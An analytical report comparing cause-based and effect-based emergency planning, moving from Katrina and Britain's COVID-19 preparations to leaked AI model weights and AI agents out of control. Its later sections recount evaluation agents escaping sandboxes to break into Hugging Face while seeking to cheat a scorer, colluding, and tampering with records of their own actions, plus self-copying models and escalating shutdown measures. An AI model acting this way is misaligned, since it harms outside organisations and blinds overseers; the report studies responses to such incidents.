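Seven weeks after GAO published its report, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast and flooded New Orleans. DHS officials had told GAO that they were less concerned about planning for natural disasters because they had so much experience and data. Critics argued that the government's focus on terrorism had weakened the country's general ability to deal with disasters. Supporters of planning by effect would expect this kind of failure.

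But Katrina is poor evidence about unforeseen events, because a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios. The storm tested whether governments could carry out their plans, and a badly supplied agency would have struggled however those plans were organised.

FEMA has also faced the opposite complaint. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* accuses the agency of neglecting war. Both complaints are that a supposedly general system prepared for one kind of cause. Policy since then has favoured general capabilities. Under a directive from President Obama, FEMA has built a system that the Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness* describes as both all-hazards and capabilities-based.

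### Influenza plans and COVID-19

Britain's experience with COVID-19 is a harder test, and it doesn't clearly favour either side. The country's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They were relying on borrowing from the nearest plan. When the pandemic came, Hallett found, the government abandoned the strategy rather than adapting it. It improvised, and ordered a lockdown for which nobody had written guidelines.

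The reliance on influenza came from how British officials grouped risks. They plan for the "common consequences" of risks, meaning the demands that different emergencies place on the same services. Before the pandemic, their risk assessments grouped similar risks under a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which had to represent the consequences, instead of trying to capture every danger.

Katharine Hammond ran the secretariat responsible for this work from 2016 to 2020. She told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything, and that the system depended on identifying the capabilities the country needed and adapting them rapidly as events unfolded. She also said her office did not realistically have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. This supports one part of the coverage argument, since separate scenarios take time that planners may not have.

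For infectious disease, officials used two scenarios. In the 2019 version, pandemic influenza made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000, while an "emerging infectious disease" modelled on SARS caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. The influenza scenario took no account of measures to stop the disease, but the other assumed that basic contact tracing would control it.

COVID-19 did not fit neatly into either category. By June 2023 it had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, a toll on the scale of the influenza scenario. But testing, tracing and isolating people were routine only for the rare and dangerous infections in the other category. NHS England had a programme for those infections, but nobody had prepared its methods for use on a larger scale. Hallett could find no good reason why the two sets of plans were so disconnected.

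The UK's experience of Covid-19 seems at first to support planning by effect. Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had planned for influenza, and the plan was no use against Covid-19. A broader plan for respiratory pandemics might have included large-scale contact tracing.

The influenza strategy was already largely a plan for effects. It described how services would cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, but included little about preventing them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, called it "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic". He thought this focus on effects was a significantly bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus.

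Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had an incentive to blame the doctrine he inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him about it, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed.

So it matters which effect planners choose. Britain's planners started from full hospitals and mass deaths, at the far right of the bow-tie. They could have started from an earlier effect, the spread of a new disease through the population, and they would then have had to consider how to slow it down. The injury requirement in California's reporting law has a similar weakness.

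Mengesha and colleagues instead write that preparations failed because nobody had anticipated that people without symptoms would transmit the virus. This is doubtful, because a table in Hallett's report records widespread infection without symptoms in all five influenza pandemics since 1918. A good influenza plan would probably have had to deal with the same problem.

COVID-19 was not really an event that nobody foresaw, either. Several witnesses and departments called it a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe beyond reasonable expectation, but Hallett rejected the description. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already caused serious outbreaks. Jimmy Whitworth, one of the inquiry's experts, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. A longer list of causes would have included one, so a cause-based planner can fairly say that the remedy was to plan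 for one more cause.

However, Britain did overlook an effect. George Osborne, a former finance minister, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. Much of the economy shut down partly because of the response, and neither a list of diseases nor a list of their medical consequences would have included that shutdown. The response to an AI emergency could also cause damage, for instance if a government ordered large data centres to disconnect without knowing that hospitals depended on them.

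### When the generic plan is too thin

Wales took grouping by effect furthest, and it went badly. In 2014 the Welsh Government's register of risks to its own work named pandemic influenza. By 2019 the register had no specific entry for it and covered all civil emergencies with the phrase "disruption event". The register's scores indicated that the government thought it had become better at limiting the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, later its most senior civil servant, admitted that the risks had been "too generalised" and that this had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

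Planners can always widen coverage by choosing a vaguer effect, but the cases it covers will then have fewer tasks in common. A plan for a "disruption event" would cover almost any emergency, including ones nobody has imagined, but it would give responders no tasks, only a list of telephone numbers. In the worked example, merging the three effects into one would lower the shared fraction.

The American fire service found a better way to handle the risk that bombers pose when they sometimes leave a second device to kill the people who come to help. A deliberate explosion calls for more caution than an accidental one because of this risk, but responders can't know on arrival which it is. Officials from five departments told GAO that they had developed protocols for entering the site of an incident and were more alert to secondary devices. GAO found that such protocols were increasingly part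 of the standard response to any emergency.

A precaution against one cause had become part of the common plan. This works when the precaution is easy enough to take every time and the delay it causes at ordinary fires does not kill more people than the bombs would.

### How far to trust these cases

None of this evidence is strong. Inquiries investigate disasters that went badly, so we hear much more about plans that failed than about plans that worked. Many things also went wrong at once. Hallett blamed overcomplicated institutions, public services already close to capacity and a failure to learn from past exercises, any of which could have made even a well-organised plan fail. She also notes that ministers dropped the 2011 strategy, so nobody ever properly tested it. We therefore cannot learn from COVID-19 how well an adapted version would have worked.

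Hindsight also affects how people label events. From the same facts, one can describe COVID-19 as a new cause of a familiar effect, which makes effect-based planning look good, or as a disease with special needs that a general plan missed. To compare the two approaches properly, one would need similar places that organised their plans differently and then faced the same unexpected emergency, and these cases don't provide that comparison.

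Exercises are a little better, because the organisers can choose an event that the participants have not prepared for. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people, deliberately used a scenario unlike previous pandemics. According to the UK government (2026), it showed that decision-making roles need to be clearer, particularly for local bodies. Confusion about who decides could arise with any disease, and Dynes and colleagues found it in disasters half a century ago. But the organisers had to think of the scenario themselves, so even Pegasus could not test how people would respond to an event that nobody had foreseen.

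### Sorting by how the emergency spreads

The replacement for Britain's influenza strategy groups diseases by how they spread, which is more promising. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) commits all four nations to prepare for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes. Some capabilities will serve all five routes, and others only one. The health department planned to spend 2026 adapting its respiratory plan to the other four routes, since a mosquito-borne disease may require insect control and one that spreads through food or water has to be stopped at its source.

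This grouping is by route of transmission, rather than by the particular virus that causes the emergency or by the final harm. The route is part of how the emergency continues, and it largely determines what will interrupt it. A plan for airborne viruses would cover a previously unknown virus that spreads through the air. It would also be specific enough for people to act on, unlike a plan for a "disruption event".

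The closest equivalent for AI would be to group emergencies by what keeps them going. A stolen model can do nothing until somebody finds computing power to run it. An uncontrolled agent also needs computing power, along with working passwords or money. Responders could try to cut off these supplies before they knew who or what had started the emergency. The fraction of other tasks that stay the same is likely to differ between a leaked model, a runaway agent and a failed power grid, so planners would have to work it out separately for each.

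## Does the response to leaked model weights depend on how they got out?

In the first few days, the response depends very little on how the weights got out. In every case, the company has to work out what is missing, close the route they took, save the records and tell the right people. The cause starts to matter when responders pursue the copy, because different authorities can act against a foreign government, a former employee, anonymous downloaders or a model running on rented computers.

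There are few real cases to check this against. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both can be right if a leak without a break-in does not count as theft. RAND's study covers how to keep weights secure and excludes plans for limiting the harm after a loss. A step-by-step comparison therefore has to rest mostly on reasoning.

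One recent breach offers limited evidence on this question. In October 2026 intruders twice got into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's bulletin, reports that they reached billing records, parts of datasets and a few customers' unfinished model weights. These were not the weights of a leading model, and the intruders mainly wanted access tokens to resell. But Fireworks has described its response in some detail, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company carried out most of it without saying who was behind the second intrusion.

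### Why nobody can recall a copy

Recovering stolen weights, unlike recovering a stolen painting, may not take them away from the thief. The thief can easily make more copies, so nobody can prove that a recovered hard drive holds the only stolen one. RAND similarly says that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the weights.

Unauthorised access to a model is a much milder problem than a leak of its weights, because the company can end it by cutting off the users. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat, including an Anthropic contractor, used the company's unreleased Mythos model without permission. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model even if Anthropic had cut off their access.

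According to RAND, the holder of a stolen model needs only computing power to run it and the model's architecture (its structure), which the holder may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which at RAND's price would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, but they show why cutting off computing power may slow a thief without stopping one. A few thousand dollars' worth of computing power is enough for some crimes, though a holder who wants to run thousands of agents needs far more and is easier to notice.

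Most of the later work is therefore about limiting what the holder can do. For example, responders can ask cloud companies to refuse service, or fix the weaknesses that the model might help someone attack. Wasil and colleagues thought these options so poor that most government preparation for this scenario should go into prevention. They wrote that weights cannot be "unreleased" and that a remedy might need international coordination with everyone who holds them. That is a good reason to spend more on prevention, but someone still has to carry out the few options that remain after a leak.

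### The response, step by step

To confirm the loss, investigators compare the suspect file with the company's own copy and establish which version it is and whether it is complete. Leading models take up terabytes, so a company can monitor for copying more easily than it could with a memo. Even so, investigators should be slow to rule out a loss. On 9 October Fireworks had seen no sign that model data had leaked, but a month later it announced that some had.

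A disloyal administrator, or a model with wide access, might have altered the logs. Investigators should therefore work from records that no suspect could have changed, and use a different model to help read them. These precautions are easy enough to take every time, so they can go in the common plan.

Responders who know how the weights got out can often close that route without knowing who used it, because different attackers can use the same route. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND study, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, and counts 38 distinct attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights. The study estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. If responders know neither the route nor the attacker, they can freeze all access to the weights, for both people and models, except for a small team they have checked.

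Fireworks similarly cancelled and replaced credentials, narrowed network access and isolated affected systems. It also switched off some self-service uploads and downloads of data, which caused its customers some inconvenience.

After the freeze, the right next step depends on the cause:

- If someone left a storage system open by mistake, correcting the setting may be enough.
- A state's intruders may have other ways back in, and the security team may want to find them all before it locks anyone out.
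- With an insider, the company has to suspend the right person, perhaps on no more than a suspicion.
- If the model may have copied itself, the company has to pause it everywhere it works on internal systems, which could halt much of the engineering and some of the security work.

Responders need to preserve evidence at almost the same time, because a hasty shutdown can wipe a computer's memory. They copy the logs, take images of the affected machines and record who handled each piece of evidence. Prosecutors will need that last record if an employee ends up in court. Researchers studying a model that copied itself will want its instructions, its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. A company can save all of this before it knows which parts it will need.

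Most notifications are also the same. The hosting firm, the police and affected customers need to know whatever the cause, and neither the EU Code's five-day deadline nor Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline depends on who took the weights. Delay leaves others exposed. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, but one of its customers, the software company Notion, first heard of the incident on 2 November. Notion then disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. On 6 November, Notion learned that the intruders might have reached its own customers' data.

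How the weights got out affects who should not be told about the response and when to go public. Responders should not use any channel that a suspected insider or the model can read. If a company has exposed its weights by accident and few people have noticed, a public announcement would prompt others to look for the file.

Whom to warn depends mainly on what the model can do. A thief can remove the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. A company can use its own tests to list in advance whom to warn, such as software makers if the model is good at finding flaws in code, or suppliers of synthetic DNA if it is good at biology. Knowing who the thief is would move some names up the list. The company also still has the model, and can use it to look for the same flaws and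 get them fixed before the thief exploits them. Defenders should not rely on the model, however, if they suspect it leaked its own weights.

How to strengthen defences after a leak depends heavily on the cause, since better storage settings won't stop a bribed engineer. But most of this work comes last, when investigators are more likely to know what happened, so planners can leave it to cause-specific branches of the plan with little downside.

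| Step | Same for all four causes? | What the cause changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the loss | Yes | Nothing, if investigators always work without the leaked model |
| Close the route | At first | Whether to watch before acting, whom to suspend, whether to pause the model |
| Preserve evidence | Nearly | Which records turn out to matter |
| Notify | Mostly | Which agency leads, which channels are safe, when to go public |
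| Find and disable copies | No | Who holds the copy and who can reach it |
| Warn likely targets | Mostly | Which targets come first |
| Strengthen defences | No | Which weakness to fix |

Four of the seven steps are the same or nearly the same however the weights got out, and another starts the same way. The exact count matters less than the order, because someone who split the work differently would get another number. With one exception, the steps that depend heavily on the cause can wait until investigators know more. The exception is finding and disabling copies, which may be urgent and is the only step that could end the emergency outright.

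### What the cause decides

| Cause | Is the copy running? | Who holds it? | Who might reach it? | Is there still access inside the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by a state | Probably soon, on the state's own hardware | One government | Diplomats | Assume so |
| Leak by an insider | Unknown | The insider and any recipients | Police and courts, if the insider is in the country | Until the company suspends the right person |
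| Accidental publication | Possibly in many places | Anyone who downloaded it | Hosting firms, for the public link | Until someone closes the link |
| Model copying itself | Probably | Nobody, or an accomplice | The cloud provider | Yes, while the model still works there |

These answers are only likely, but they suggest that the causes hardest to deal with differ from those that spread a model furthest. Courts and cloud companies can do almost nothing about a state that steals weights, but the state has a strong reason to keep the model to itself, so there may be only one holder to bargain with. Accidental publication involves no enemy but could give the model to thousands of people.

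Accidents of this kind are plausible. In *Anthropic's Two Security Incidents Confirmed a Held-Back Frontier Model Called Mythos*, Basckeira writes that close to 3,000 Anthropic files turned up in an unsecured, publicly searchable store in March 2026. The files included a draft announcement of Mythos, but no one has reported that they included its weights.

An insider who leaks model weights can be prosecuted, but an arrest does not bring back what they shared. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. An insider may also know how the model was built, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of this knowledge. Responders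 to an insider leak therefore have to ask what else the person knew, as well as where the weights went.

A model that has copied itself to a rented server is easier to reach in one respect, because the cloud provider can switch the server off, though it has to act before the copy moves on. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to show that governments need to settle in advance who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal powers could compel the provider to help. The same powers would be useful against an insider or a criminal who rented a server to run stolen weights, so a government need not justify them by self-copying alone. If the copy is acting on its own, responders also have to deal with an out-of-control agent.

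The causes can also overlap. In Wasil and colleagues' stolen-weights scenario, a foreign state gets the weights, probably with help from someone inside the company. A team with a separate plan for each cause would need to reconcile its plans for state theft and for insider leaks during the emergency.

In the first days, it is probably more useful to know whether the copy is running and whether the culprit still has access than to know who the culprit is. Responders can sometimes establish the first two without the third. A cloud provider can see that a server is busy without knowing who set it up, and new unauthorised activity on the company's network shows that a person or a model still has access.

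### How long does a stolen lead last?

A leaked model adds most to the danger while its holder can't get an equally capable one elsewhere. That period ends when developers release an open-weight model of the same ability, one whose weights anyone may download. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks such models and reports that the best on its list, GLM-5.2, came out 3.4 months after a closed model of the same level. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, and in October it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

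If the gap stays constant, a rough rule follows:

months of lead left = gap − months since the model's release

With a general gap of about three months, weights that leak two months after release give the holder about one more month of general advantage, but four or five months in cybersecurity. Weights that leak two months before release give five months of general advantage and eight or nine in cybersecurity. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are the real risk to US interests, and these figures support at least part of that argument.

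The size of the gap is uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* disagrees, putting the smallest gap around DeepSeek R1, one month later. Planners would be unwise to treat three months as more than a lower estimate.

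The danger also remains after the lead runs out, because by then everybody has the ability. According to an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. Someone who steals a model can also do a great deal of harm in three months, or use it to help build a better one. If the model copied itself, the lead matters less, because the main worry is what the copy is trying to do.

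The gap is still useful as a deadline. If a stolen model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals will have to fix those flaws within months anyway, before open-weight models can find them too. The leak brings that deadline forward. Warning hospitals about the flaws and helping to fix them would therefore be useful even if the report of a leak turned out to be false.

### Distillation

Distillation is a borderline case. Developers use it to train one model to imitate another's answers. Just Security calls the technique well established and often legitimate. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of using it against American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the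 companies broke the developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Distillation passed on some of the ability of the American companies' models without releasing any weights, but how much is in dispute. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank that favours government action, concedes that a teacher's answers do not always improve the student, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, an important method in which a model learns from rewards.

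Much of the response to leaked weights does not fit distillation, because the student is a different model and there is no stolen file to confirm or copy to disable. The student learns through the company's own product, which the company cannot close without turning away its customers. But the company keeps some control that it would not have over a stolen copy, because a student needs a supply of answers. The agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to an April report in Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up as detection improves.

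A plan could cover both problems by defining the effect as "the model's abilities have spread", but the shared tasks would then shrink to little more than notifying people, pooling information and warning targets. Defining the effect as a copy of the weights outside the owner's control excludes distillation, but gives the people on duty much more to act on.

The two problems still affect each other. If the agencies are right about how much the Chinese companies rely on distillation, successful countermeasures against it would leave some of the best open-weight models further behind the leading American models. A stolen copy of a leading American model would then keep its value for longer.

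## Does the response to an AI agent out of control depend on why it is out of control?

In the first hours, the response depends mostly on where the agent is running and who can switch it off. The cause matters more later, when somebody has to decide whether the agent is safe to switch back on. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

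### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at attacking software, so it tested them on ExploitGym, a collection of hard hacking problems. It turned off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and ran them in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents escaped while looking for ways to cheat on the test, and got into other companies' computers. The test used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with safeguards, and a research model it never meant to release.

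| Date (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access; their last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
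| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's security team at 12:03, and responders start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish their own |

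Most of these dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Other accounts give different dates, mostly because they mix up different events. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th", but 8 July was a Wednesday. Agents reached the internet that Wednesday, and Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on Thursday 9 July. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) treats the agents' two and a half days inside Hugging Face as a prelude to the attack, although they were the attack itself. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists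 OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI's report dates the contact to 17 July. OpenAI's own accounts also differ, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, while the technical report has it back online on 6 July.

A more important ambiguity is in the announcement of 21 July, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true, but the team discovered it six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents.

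### What Hugging Face could do without knowing whose agents they were

Hugging Face could do nearly everything needed to protect itself. Its monitoring tools connected several weak signals and identified an attack. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, nobody paged the on-call team at once because the system had not marked the alert as critical. Once staff responded, they shut down the vulnerable service and cut off the intruder's access.

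By 16 July the company had also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside investigators and told the police. It did all this without knowing which model was behind the attack, or whether somebody had tampered with a commercial model or downloaded an open one. The steps would have been the same if the attacker had been a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

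The company also started replacing credentials that it had no evidence anyone had stolen. This turned out to be sensible, because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

It did matter that the intruder was an AI, because it left investigators more than 17,000 recorded actions to read. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. This advice applies whatever the cause, so it belongs in a common plan. Running the model locally also keeps the evidence away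 from a hosted model that may itself be involved in the incident, as GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be.

However, Hugging Face could protect only itself. The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, and between 13 and 19 July they turned to attacking OpenAI's network.

### What only OpenAI could do

OpenAI could stop the agents where they were running. Its responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July they had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away its weights, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. A company can evidently lose track of copies on its own machines, and copies on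 someone else's would probably be harder to track.

OpenAI could also look for other victims. It found that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and began notifying the owners. Hugging Face could not see most of this.

So attribution was valuable because it showed who operated the agents. OpenAI did not need to know why they had misbehaved to stop the tests. It began stopping them a day before it connected them with Hugging Face, and more than five weeks before the outside investigators published their account of the agents' reasoning.

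The two companies made the connection almost by accident. They had been in touch three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a worried customer. OpenAI's investigators later found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

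A response plan could make that comparison routine. Anyone who finds an unknown agent in their systems would send the server names, accounts and times to every large AI developer and cloud company, and ask whether the agent was theirs. They could do this without knowing the cause, and it might have saved several days in July. It would do little about an agent that a criminal was running on private hardware, because none of the companies would identify it as theirs.

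### The same effect from an open door

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day, once it saw that some models might have had internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it told the affected organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

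Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The cases were easy to miss, as *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

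The cause was different from that in OpenAI's case. A testing environment run by another company was misconfigured, which left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they acted on that assumption.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own, which had a third cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

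The agents at OpenAI broke out. Anthropic had left its agents a way out by mistake, and the institute's testers had given theirs one on purpose. The owner of an invaded computer would have had the same work to do in all three cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also both responded first by stopping the tests, though Anthropic did so when it had only a suspicion.

The necessary repairs differed. Correcting a setting closes an accidental connection to the internet, but it would not have stopped agents that were looking for a way out. When testers deliberately give a model internet access, the connection is not a fault, so they have to change how the model uses it or how closely they watch the model.

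These incidents were easier to respond to than the cases planners fear most, because they happened during tests and the testers could stop the runs. If an agent had moved to servers rented under a false name, responders would be in Hugging Face's position, able to defend themselves but unable to reach the source.

### Was this loss of control?

The answer depends on how one defines loss of control. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws and research papers and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it broadly, to include an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators. Other definitions require that nobody has a clear way to regain control.

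The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a definition near the strict end, under which AI systems must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this wording to focus on catastrophes.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the July incident qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
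| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Acting beyond the intended scope is enough | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguably, until OpenAI noticed |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control causes death or injury | No |

A loose definition of loss of control would include many small faults, and Stix and colleagues worry about people crying wolf. A strict definition is a bigger problem for responders, because they learn how hard it is to regain control only by trying. The same behaviour might have met the strict definition if OpenAI had noticed the agents a month later.

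Describing an AI agent as "outside anyone's control" is also partly a claim about the cause. On 16 July Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had been in its systems, but not whether a person was directing it. Its announcement compared the intruder to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, a term that would ordinarily mean a criminal's tool. If Hugging Face had had separate plans for loss of control and for cyberattacks, it would sensibly have used the one for cyberattacks. A plan organised by effect would be better if it started from what the victim can observe, which is an agent taking actions that nobody authorised.

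### The case for two plans

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, makes the clearest argument that an AI agent out of control needs two different responses, depending on the cause. He first sets aside the scenarios in which regaining control is impossible. A response plan cannot help with those, so he wants governments to make them less likely, for example by ensuring that people can always shut off power stations by hand. He then divides the remaining scenarios by cause.

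In accidental loss of control, people may depend on AI so heavily that they can't turn it off, or many systems may react to one another faster than anyone can supervise, though no system is trying to escape human authority. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They suit problems that stop once the connections between systems are broken. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

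He recommends escalating in steps against an adversary, on the model of the escalation ladder in nuclear strategy. Officials authorise each step deliberately, more senior people approve the more drastic steps, and nobody relaxes a measure until they have verified that the threat has gone. The response differs because an adversary adapts. It may lie low during a shutdown, or leave a copy that starts again when the power comes back, so lifting the measures too early lets the threat resume.

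Three classes of severity cut across the two causes:

| Class | How far containment goes | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination |
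| 2 | Widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Responders should move up to the next class of measures only when the incident's harm is about as great as the harm those measures would do. Class 2 measures could affect billions of people through lost food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose power permanently. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

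The two columns have more in common than he suggests. At Class 1, both involve splitting up networks and restricting computing power. The cause mainly changes who or what starts the measures and when they end, and planners could handle that difference with one set of measures and two sets of rules for using them. Engineers would disconnect a cloud region the same way in either case.

He also gives a political reason for keeping the two apart. Circuit breakers resemble safety devices that people already accept, so governments could install them now at fairly low cost. But preparing to shut down national networks against a hostile AI needs national-security approval. If a government combined them in one programme, the argument over the drastic measures might delay the easy ones.

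### When the two kinds look alike

The scheme depends on responders telling an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how they would do so. His framework leaves out detection and verification, and he writes that a response should still work when both are functioning poorly. It is hard to see how it could if responders need detection to choose between two plans.

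In one of his own scenarios, AI systems embedded in many kinds of infrastructure begin to coordinate. Their behaviour resembles hostile action but comes from the complexity of the whole system. He classes this as accidental, but on the first day an operator would see much the same thing as in an attack by a rogue AI.

The July incident is a real but much smaller case of this kind. In Fortune's (2026) account, it was close to innocent because the AI was just completing its task and did not know it was hacking. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's reconstruction told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

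For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because they thought it would help the group cheat.

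Much of this fits Gruetzemacher's description of an accident. Nobody designed the cooperation, and the agents were pursuing a passing score rather than power. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. But they also behaved like adversaries. They knew they were breaking rules, and when Hugging Face closed one route, they found another. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful tampering, all of it small-scale. The reasoning the investigators saw was only about deceiving the scorer, not people, but false records mislead human investigators too.

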